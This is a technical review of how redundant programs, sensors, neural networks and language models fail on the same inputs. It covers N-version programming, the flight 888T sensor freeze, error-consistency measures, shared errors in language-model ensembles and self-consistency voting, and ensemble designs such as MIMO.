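Les Hatton argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that three programs of ordinary quality with a majority vote can be a better investment than one excellent program, even when the three programs' failures are dependent. He also expected the advantage to grow as programs become more reliable.

In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) checked this against existing data. In the 1986 experiment, single programs failed on an average of 698 inputs per million. All possible groups of three with a majority vote failed on an average of 37, or 19 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. To imitate a better development process, the researchers removed the worst programs one by one and repeated the calculation each time. The improvement fell to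 7-fold after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92-fold after 15. On the whole, these results support Hatton.

The data from NASA's 20 programs showed the opposite trend. The programs ran under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Voting made failures 64 times rarer where single programs failed on 0.6% of inputs, but only twice as rare where they failed on 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues conceded that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but they rejected Hatton's view as a general rule because the two experiments showed opposite trends.

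The choice therefore depends on how much voting reduces failures for the programs at hand and how much more reliable a single program would become with the budget of three. A developer seldom knows either in advance. Spending more on one program might match a twofold reduction in failures, but a 19-fold reduction would be hard to match this way.

### Programs written by coding agents

Coding agents are language models that write, run and correct programs using software tools. They have made additional versions of a program very cheap to produce, which removes much of the old objection to N-version programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with these agents, using the original specification, 200 acceptance tests and one million random inputs. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages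 into 69 configurations and gave each configuration one attempt. The acceptance tests were passed by 48 configurations, and 12 of the other 21 failed to deliver a program in the required form.

The table compares the two experiments. The average for groups of three in the students' column comes from Littlewood and colleagues.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
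| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | 126 | 115.36 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures, single program | 698 | 387.44 |
| Average failures, three programs with a vote | 37 | 130.99 |

The agents' programs also failed together more often than independence predicts, but by a factor of 3.7 instead of 10. Yet voting reduced their average failures only threefold, compared with 19-fold for the students' programs. A joint failure is any input on which at least two programs fail, so the number of joint failures doesn't show how many programs fail on each input, and the agents made one mistake repeatedly.

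Programs made that mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of them calculated the circle through all three points. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs sometimes answered no when the right answer was yes. Programs in all three languages made this mistake. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

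Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. The other 5,452 failed on an average of about 416 inputs and a maximum of 419, so nearly all of them must contain at least two programs with the same mistake. The number of failures varied among single programs, but with voting it was nearly always either zero or about 416. A randomly chosen group of three has a 68% chance of having no observed failures, compared with 56% for a single program.

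Much of the drop from 387.44 to 130.99, which Ron and colleagues regard as strong evidence that the method is useful, comes from outvoting one bad program. That program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average, while the other 47 average about 173 failures. A program that fails as often as the bad one has roughly a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests, but less than one chance in 10,000 of passing 1,000. Longer testing would therefore have achieved part of the same gain without voting.

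Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues covered many more problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). They had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. On average, a single remaining program passed all the tests for its problem 88% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. These gains were 43% and 44%, respectively, of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently.

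Using different models helped most, changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference. Groups of three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the possible gain, while groups that included at least two models achieved 44%. Even so, no combination did better than the best model alone. GPT-OSS solved 98% of the problems for which its programs passed the basic tests, while the strongest pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97%. Most of the twelve models are small or older, so today's leading models would probably score higher, but higher scores alone would not make their errors independent.

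Nogueira and colleagues calculated the gain expected if programs failed independently as if all the tests for a problem were equally difficult, so some of the shortfall may reflect uneven difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. They also read about 650 faulty programs and found shared reasoning errors behind failures that looked different. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it.

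### Two frozen sensors on flight 888T

Devices of the same design can also suffer common-mode failures. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operating as XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. David and Sartorius (2011), who both worked for the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, describe its inquiry in *Hands across the sea*.

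The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift, which the A320's computers normally prevent. Three days before the flight, maintenance workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into at least two of them and froze at cruising altitude. According to extracts from the BEA's final report that Albright reproduces, one sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees and the other at 3.8. Because they stuck at nearly the same time and value, the monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

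The crew later slowed the aircraft to demonstrate its stall protection, which never activated because the two frozen sensors still indicated a normal cruising angle. The third sensor was working and set off the stall warning when the aircraft was already close to a stall.

In a similar incident in November 2014, two of the three sensors froze on an Airbus A321, a longer version of the A320, as it climbed over northern Spain. The interim report by the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015) explained that the computers compare each sensor's reading with the average of all three and reject a sensor that deviates too far. If two sensors agree, the third is always twice as far from the average as they are, so it reaches the limit first. The computers also use only sensors 1 and 2 for further calculations unless one of them has been rejected. On this flight, they rejected sensor 3,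 the only one that still worked, and pushed the nose down. The pilots regained control and landed safely.

Sensors 1 and 2 were also the ones that froze on flight 888T. If that aircraft's computers followed the same rule, the third sensor could not have restored the protection, whether or not the computers rejected it. This is consistent with the BEA's finding that the two blocked sensors disabled the protection while the third was working.

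Comparing two different kinds of measurement did detect the problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The results differed, so a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice the message.

The frozen sensors were only one cause of the accident. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA report, the pilots had no training for check flights and improvised after air traffic control refused some of their manoeuvres. They began the low-speed check at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus specified 14,000, and waited for the protection to activate while their speed fell. The automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, fully towards nose-up. When the stall warning sounded, the captain applied full thrust, which raised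 the nose further. The computers then switched to a mode without automatic trim, and nobody trimmed the nose down manually. The BEA also cited poor coordination among the three pilots in the cockpit and possible fatigue.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, has since required certain aircraft of this family to have new flight-control computers that are better at detecting blocked angle-of-attack sensors, including several blocked at once.

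## Do different neural networks make the same mistakes?

When two neural networks are both wrong on an input, comparing their answers exposes the error only if the answers differ. To measure shared error, one therefore has to specify whether to count matching wrong answers, differing ones, or both, and how often these would occur by chance.

### Measuring shared error

Take the mixed pair from Doran and Reif's digit experiment, with one fully connected network and one convolutional one. At least one of the two was wrong on 177 of the 10,000 images, both were wrong on 25, and they gave the same wrong digit on 19. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, split the rate of identical wrong answers into two factors:

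P(same wrong answer | at least one wrong) = P(both wrong | at least one wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

For the digits, this is 14.1% × 76% = 10.7%. The two networks seldom fail together, but when they do, they usually choose the same wrong digit.

Raw agreement gives a very different impression. These networks are either both right or both wrong on 98.5% of the images, which makes them look almost identical. But they are right on 99.6% and 98.4% of the images, and two independent networks with those accuracies would match on 98.0%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a statistic they called error consistency, which they adapted from a measure of agreement between human raters:

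κ = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

Two models match on an input when both are right or both are wrong. For independent models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected rate of matches is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The statistic κ compares the observed rate of matches with this expected rate. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that are always right and wrong together. For the digit networks, κ is about 0.24. If two models are equally accurate, κ equals their error correlation ρ.

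The correction matters most when models are accurate. Two independent models that are each 95% accurate match on 90.5% of inputs but have a κ of 0. Two models that are each 70% accurate and match on 90% of inputs have a κ of 0.76.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which counts them as a disagreement and also uses the probabilities that language models assign to each option. CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. CAPA then corrects for chance in the same way as κ. If one model gives two options 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.51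 and 0.49, their top answers differ, but CAPA treats the models as almost identical.

A chance correction of this kind assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options, but every model may tend to choose the same wrong option. Tieman and Markou therefore used all the other models' wrong answers to the same question to estimate how often two wrong answers would coincide. With this baseline, the measure shows whether two models are more alike than models in general. An engineer who wants to know how many wrong answers a comparison will miss needs the uncorrected rate of identical wrong answers instead. The comparison misses an error whenever both models give the same wrong answer, whether every model tends to give it or only those two do.

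### Early findings from image classifiers

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% for equally accurate models with independent errors. This corresponds to a κ of about 0.6. A follow-up, *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), found that the images the less accurate model of a pair got right and the more accurate one got wrong made up less than 9% of the total for every pair, and less than 5% for about three quarters of pairs. Even a perfect arbiter choosing between the two models in a pair could therefore add fewer than nine percentage points to the better one's accuracy.

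Using different architectures did little to prevent shared mistakes. Among the networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested on line drawings, the two with the most similar errors (κ = 0.79) came from different design families and had 18 and 121 layers. People made different mistakes from the networks. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. A person would therefore have been a more independent check on these networks than another network.

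### Hundreds of language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They did this for each pair of models on two public leaderboards that record every model's answer to every question. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, runs one leaderboard, and Stanford University runs the other, Helm.

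| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer if models chose at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer observed, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rates differ because a question on Helm has three wrong options, while most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have nine. Some pairs of models gave nearly identical wrong answers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so a customer who bought both as a safeguard would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

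Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate which features go with shared errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts a rate 13.5 points higher on Helm and 5 points higher on Hugging Face, even if the models have different developers.

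Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

This trend may have another cause. Better models answer the easy questions correctly, so the questions they still miss may be the ones with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Identical wrong answers would then become more common even if the models had not become more alike. Kim and colleagues' measure is open to this objection because it uses only the questions that both models miss. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of their trend. They called this analysis preliminary, and it does not rule out tempting options or faulty answer keys.

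Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. An arbiter between disputing modules may likewise favour the one whose mistakes most resemble its own.

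### Does a different developer help?

Taking modules from different developers makes their errors only slightly less correlated. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured error correlations among 15 models from mid-2026. On a mixture of fairly easy tests, the average correlation was 0.53 for pairs of models from the same developer and 0.46 for pairs from different developers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the votes of nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

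Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explained why even a clear drop in correlation can achieve little. If two models have error rates q₁ and q₂ and error correlation ρ, then:

P(both wrong) = q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

Two models with error rates q₁ and q₂ would both be wrong on a fraction q₁q₂ of inputs if their errors were independent. Correlation accounts for the rest of the overlap. If two models from one developer are each wrong 20% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they are both wrong on 9.8% of inputs. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another developer, with a correlation of 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. But if the new model is wrong 25% of the time, both are wrong on 9.5% of inputs, which is almost no improvement.

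Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models from five families, which judged whether statements were true. They read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, it was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%, partly because two families had only one model each and those models were less accurate than average. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than knowing which families its models come from.

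Most measures of shared error require the correct answers, which a system in use does not have. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this requirement by pairing each statement with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one of the two is true, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error, and this can be detected without knowing which statement is false. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, both models accept the false statement ten times, and that in those ten cases they both accept the true statement six times and both reject it four times. The check finds six of the ten shared errors. It misses the other four because two models that were both correct would also accept one statement and reject its opposite.

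In the experiments, the check found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset, after the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes. The result is only a lower limit, because models trained to answer opposites consistently could pass the check and still share many errors.

### The all-wrong rate

A system with many modules can still answer correctly when two of them fail together, if another is right. Chen therefore studied the all-wrong rate β, the share of inputs on which every module is wrong. Any rule that passes on one of the modules' answers must be wrong on those inputs, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. This limit applies to every kind of vote, a gate that selects one module, and an arbiter that chooses between the modules' answers, but not to an arbiter that can write a new answer.

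The limit also shows how much such a rule could add to the best module. It can help only on inputs where the best module is wrong and some other module is right:

largest possible gain = P(best module wrong) − β

In the digit experiment, this is the difference between the convolutional network's 42 errors and the 25 that would remain with a perfect arbiter.

With three or more modules, the correlations between pairs of modules do not determine β, just as they do not determine the accuracy of a majority vote. Chen proved this with a four-question example. The table shows which modules get each question wrong in two different sets of three modules.

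| Question | Wrong in the first set | Wrong in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both sets, every module is wrong on two of the four questions and every pair is wrong together on exactly one, so the error correlation of every pair is zero. But the all-wrong rate is 0% in the first set and 25% in the second. The majority vote is right on only one question in the first set and on three in the second, so majority voting does much worse in the set with the higher limit. A low all-wrong rate means that at least one module is usually right, but a rule may still not select that module's answer.

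Chen measured β on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems without answer options. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model had attempted, an all-wrong rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Chen tested whether pairwise correlations would have predicted this rate, using a hidden-score calculation like that of Turkmen and colleagues. The calculation gave 2.1%, or about seven problems, with one average correlation for all pairs, and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair.

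The gap grows with the number of models. For two models the calculation is exact by design, but for 67 the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4. A small group of problems that defeats every model would have this effect. Let π be the share of such problems, and suppose that on the others each of m models fails independently with probability a. Then:

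β = π + (1 − π)aᵐ

As m grows, β levels off at π, while the hidden-score prediction keeps falling towards zero. In the earlier glare example, π is 5%.

The ratio is based on only 17 problems, so the intervals are wide. Chen also excluded versions of the models that reason at length before answering, and these might have solved some of the 17. The excess over the prediction also appeared in two other tests, one of harder mathematics and one of programming. The table gives the number of problems that all the models got wrong in these tests and in a set of graduate-level science questions that Chen used in two formats.

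| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 |
| Science, same questions without options | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

Removing the options from the science questions raised the all-wrong rate from zero to 12.7%. The free answers came from fewer models, and five other models graded them. Every model missed 10 questions, but that number fell to 3 with the most lenient grading and rose to 19 with the strictest. Lucky guesses explain part of the difference between the two formats. If 52 models guessed blindly among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is about three in ten million, so an all-wrong rate of zero on a multiple-choice test is no evidence that any of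 the models knew the answers.

### When a vote loses to the best model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues concluded that voting does not help because the models fail together.

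Unequal accuracy is probably part of the reason too, since the weakest model scored 57.7% and had the same vote as the strongest. The vote still scored almost ten points above the models' average of 74.6% and beat 11 of the 15. It would have been a good choice for someone who couldn't tell which model was best.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues interpreted as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. But with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The 14-point gap between 98.4% and the vote's accuracy therefore greatly overstates how much a better way of combining the answers could improve accuracy.

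Chen's results also show that combining a strong model with weaker ones can lower accuracy. Across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, the majority vote was on average ten points less accurate than the group's best member on the harder test, and two points less accurate on the easier mixture. Averaging numerical answers can fail in a similar way. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Different models erred in the same direction on the same questions, and none of the thousands of mixed teams was significantly better than the best team that used repeated answers from one model.

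Voting has done better among models of similar accuracy. Chen chose six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% and compared votes among three different models with votes among three answers from the best one. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model. The mixed groups were more accurate in all 60 random divisions of the data, by 1 to 5 percentage points and by 2.7 on average. On MATH-500, where different models had more similar errors, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance. Tieman and Markou selected groups of five models for diversity and got about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than from other equally capable groups.

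These gains are real but modest, and it is easier to beat repeated answers from one model, or other groups of the same average ability, than to beat the best model available. The 1986 programs gained far more from voting because few of them failed on any one input, so the right answer usually had a majority. If 87% of wrong votes go to the same option, the right answer often has no majority.

### Why the mistakes coincide

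Some inputs are harder than others, which makes networks fail on the same ones, as Eckhardt and Lee argued for separately written programs. This does not explain why the networks also choose the same wrong answer. If two models were both wrong and had no preference among three wrong options, they would agree only a third of the time. Kim and colleagues observed 60% agreement on Helm, so something must draw the models to the same option.

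Training data is a likely cause, because language models learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same misconception or lack the same fact. One question in the Colombian test depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that was too recent for the models' training data, and only one of the 15 models answered it correctly. But Kim, Goel, Chen and their colleagues all compared finished models. None of them trained similar models on different data to see how much their errors would differ, so the size of this effect is unknown. Later stages of training may matter too, since Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity in models given extra training to follow instructions. They also found that replacing the usual transformer architecture with Mamba might not be enough to make the errors more diverse.

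Models can also fail the same question because the question is flawed. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on bioengineering questions, then asked experts to review the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had got right. The experts did not know which were which. Of the 20 hardest questions, they recommended keeping 4 unchanged, revising 14 and removing 2. Of the 20 easiest, they recommended keeping 15 and revising 5. They attributed many of the near-universal failures to ambiguous wording or to questions with more than one defensible answer.

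Manrique and colleagues found similar problems among their ten hardest questions. Two referred to a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, one concerned a point legal scholars disagree on, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". In two others, the right answer was "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a concrete option.

Faulty questions do not explain most shared error, however. In the experiments with Fermi questions, an audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%. Gorbett and colleagues measured an error correlation between models' direct answers of 0.28 on a collection of simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes, and 0.24 on TruthfulQA, the dataset with the least reliable labels. If wrong labels were the main cause, the correlation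 should have been much higher on TruthfulQA.

These findings are compatible, because the experts in the bioengineering study reviewed only the extremes. Bad questions can be a small part of a test and still make up most of the few that nearly every model misses, and the all-wrong rate depends entirely on those few. If ten of the 17 problems in Chen's mathematics test had a wrong answer key, or a correct answer in a form that the automatic grader did not accept, the count would fall to the seven predicted from the average correlation. Anyone who measures an all-wrong rate should therefore read the questions that every model missed before treating the rate as a limit on what the modules can do.

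## How can sub-networks be made to fail on different inputs?

Modules make the same mistakes partly because they share weights, training data or a camera. A designer can reduce what they share, but this usually takes more resources. Repeated answers from one network use all the same weights and need no extra training. Sub-networks inside one network share some of their weights, while fully separate networks each need their own training and computing time.

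### One network voting with itself

A language model chooses each word at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same question can follow different reasoning and reach different answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that uses this variation. The user asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering, draws several responses, and accepts the most common final answer. The method needs no second model and no further training.

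Samples for a given question are independent because each run makes its own random draws. But independence doesn't help if the model gives some wrong answer more often than the right one. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote fails. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes a short proof of this.

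Voting over repeated samples removes errors that vary from run to run, but it makes an error that the model usually repeats more likely to win. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time. On the first question, its wrong answers are split among six values, each given 10% of the time, so a vote over many samples is almost always right. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time. A vote of five samples is then right 32% of the time, a vote of 25 only 15%, and a very large vote almost never.

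Both effects appear in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), which tested two small models on 198 hard science questions. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and 65.7% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 percentage points, which outweighed many smaller losses.

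A model can often be wrong even when most of its repeated samples give the same answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course had collected, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model with similar accuracy, reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. Ding also shuffled the options and found that some of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content.

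*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that wrong answers a model repeats across samples stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow. Adding evidence from a second model made these errors easier to detect.

Sampling a model again often repeats the same mistake. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested models on planning sequences of steps with software tools. With Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won the vote again in 24 of 25 cases after resampling. Changing how the model generated plans made little difference for Qwen, where the same wrong plan still won in 14 of 15 cases, but it helped more with GPT-4o-mini, where this happened in only 5 of 22. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted how individual voters would vote and gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of them. For the group of voters it predicted worst,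 using five runs instead of one did not measurably reduce the error.

One might expect long written reasoning to make a model's errors more varied. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning the user can switch on or off without changing its weights. Each version answered every problem eight times. If n of the eight answers are wrong, and nₐ of those give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is:

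C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If five answers are wrong and four of them are identical, 12 of the 20 ordered pairs of wrong answers match, so C is 0.6. Switching reasoning on raised average C for both model sizes on all five benchmarks. For the larger model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also made errors less frequent, so the errors with and without it came partly from different problems. Althoubi could restrict nine of the comparisons to problems where the model had made at least two errors both with and without reasoning, and C still rose in all nine.

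Voting was no less useful overall when errors were more uniform. With reasoning, fewer than half of the answers were right on 14% of problems, down from 37%, so matching errors could decide the vote on fewer problems. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote.

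### Several heads on one trunk

A network can also produce several answers in a single run. In the simplest design, a shared trunk turns the image into a set of internal features, and several heads, which are separate output layers, each classify those features. The heads start from different random weights, but they all receive the same features. If the trunk produces the same features for a 20 sign with glare as for a 70 sign, no head can distinguish the two signs, and the heads agree on the trunk's error.

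*Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) compared this design with less closely connected ones. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on copies with blur, frost effects and other damage. In TreeNet, the branching network, the members share the early layers but each has its own final group of layers. Every design averages its members' probabilities.

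| Design | Accuracy | Accuracy on damaged images | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.8% | 51.4% | 0.632 |
| Three heads on one trunk | 79.5% | 52.1% | 0.636 |
| Branching network, three branches | 80.8% | 53.5% | 0.961 |
| Three sub-networks (MIMO) | 82.0% | 53.7% | 0.639 |
| Four separate networks | 82.7% | 54.1% | 2.536 |

The three heads gave nearly identical predictions on all test images, so averaging them did not help on undamaged images. The branches differed more, but each had to compute its own final layers, which made the network about 50% slower.

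### Training sub-networks to ignore each other

The fourth design in the table, Havasi and colleagues' multi-input multi-output method (MIMO), relies on the spare capacity of large networks. Other researchers had shown that a network can lose 70–80% of its connections without becoming less accurate, which suggests that three or four smaller networks could fit inside it.

To build three sub-networks, the designer enlarges the first layer to accept three images at once and adds three output heads. The layers in between stay the same. Each training step uses three images chosen independently at random, such as a cat, a truck and a frog. The first head must classify the first image, the second head the second, and the third head the third. Training reduces the sum of their errors. The truck and the frog carry no information about the first image, so signals from them only disturb the first head.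 Training therefore weakens the connections that carry those signals, and each head comes to depend on its own path through the shared layers.

In use, MIMO puts the same image into all three positions. The three heads classify it by largely separate paths in a single run, and MIMO averages their outputs. The extra connections add only 0.03% to the number of weights. On CIFAR-100, MIMO achieved about three quarters of the gain from four separate networks while taking only 1% longer than a single network.

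The researchers tested whether the paths were separate by changing one input while holding the others fixed. Almost every internal unit responded to only one of the inputs. The sub-networks also disagreed about as often as separately trained networks do, which is a modest standard because separately trained networks make many of the same mistakes. The sub-networks still learn from the same data and run on the same hardware, so a wrong label or a memory fault can affect all of them.

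Every added sub-network leaves less capacity for the others. In these experiments, combined performance peaked at two to four sub-networks and then declined. ResNet-50, a standard image network, lacked the capacity for even two independent sub-networks on ImageNet. Havasi and colleagues therefore gave both sub-networks the same image in 60% of the training examples, which let them share useful features but also made them more alike. Accuracy rose from 76.1% for a single network to 77.5%, the same as four separate networks. A network with two branches reached 78.1%, though it took about a third longer than the single network.

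### Separate networks

Separate networks can differ in their random starting weights, training data, architecture or sensor. The usual ensemble of large networks varies only the starting weights, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.8% to 82.7%. But the networks all learn from the same images, including any mislabelled ones.

A designer can vary the training data by leaving out different examples for each network. In the 1990s, Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, trained five networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples. Leaving out a different 40 examples for each network gave the same combined error as training all five on all 200. In other set-ups, leaving examples out sometimes raised the combined error and sometimes lowered it. Any two networks in this experiment still shared 120 of their 160 training examples. Reducing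 this overlap would require more data, or smaller training sets that make each network less accurate.

Giving sub-networks different architectures can help them fail on different inputs, if the alternative is also accurate. In Doran and Reif's digit-recognition work, a fully connected network and a convolutional one shared far fewer wrong answers than two fully connected networks did, partly because the convolutional network was more accurate.

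Giving sub-networks different input sources can remove causes of shared failure that changes to the networks cannot. Glare in a camera image affects every network that reads the image, but it does not affect a stored map of speed limits. The map has its own errors, such as a limit that has since changed, but these are mostly unrelated to the weather.

### How disagreement reduces the error of an average

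For modules that output numbers, Krogh and Vedelsby showed exactly how much disagreement helps. Let fᵢ be the output of network i and t the true value. The ensemble outputs the weighted average f̄ = Σwᵢfᵢ, where the weights wᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Writing fᵢ − t as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − t) and squaring gives:

Σwᵢ(fᵢ − t)² = Σwᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − t)Σwᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − t)²

The middle term is zero, because the weighted deviations from an average cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

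(f̄ − t)² = Σwᵢ(fᵢ − t)² − Σwᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the ensemble is the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby called the ambiguity. Suppose three equally weighted networks estimate the distance to a sign as 19, 22 and 25 metres, and the true distance is 20. Their squared errors are 1, 4 and 25, which average 10. Their average estimate is 22, and their squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. The ensemble's squared error is 10 − 6 = 4. The ensemble's error can never exceed the members' average, but it can exceed the error of the best member, which is 1 here.

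The disagreement term does not depend on the true value, so an engineer can measure it on inputs without known answers. Since the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, the members' average squared error is at least as large as their disagreement. Some members must therefore have large errors when disagreement is strong, but members that agree closely may still all be inaccurate.

### Why votes are different

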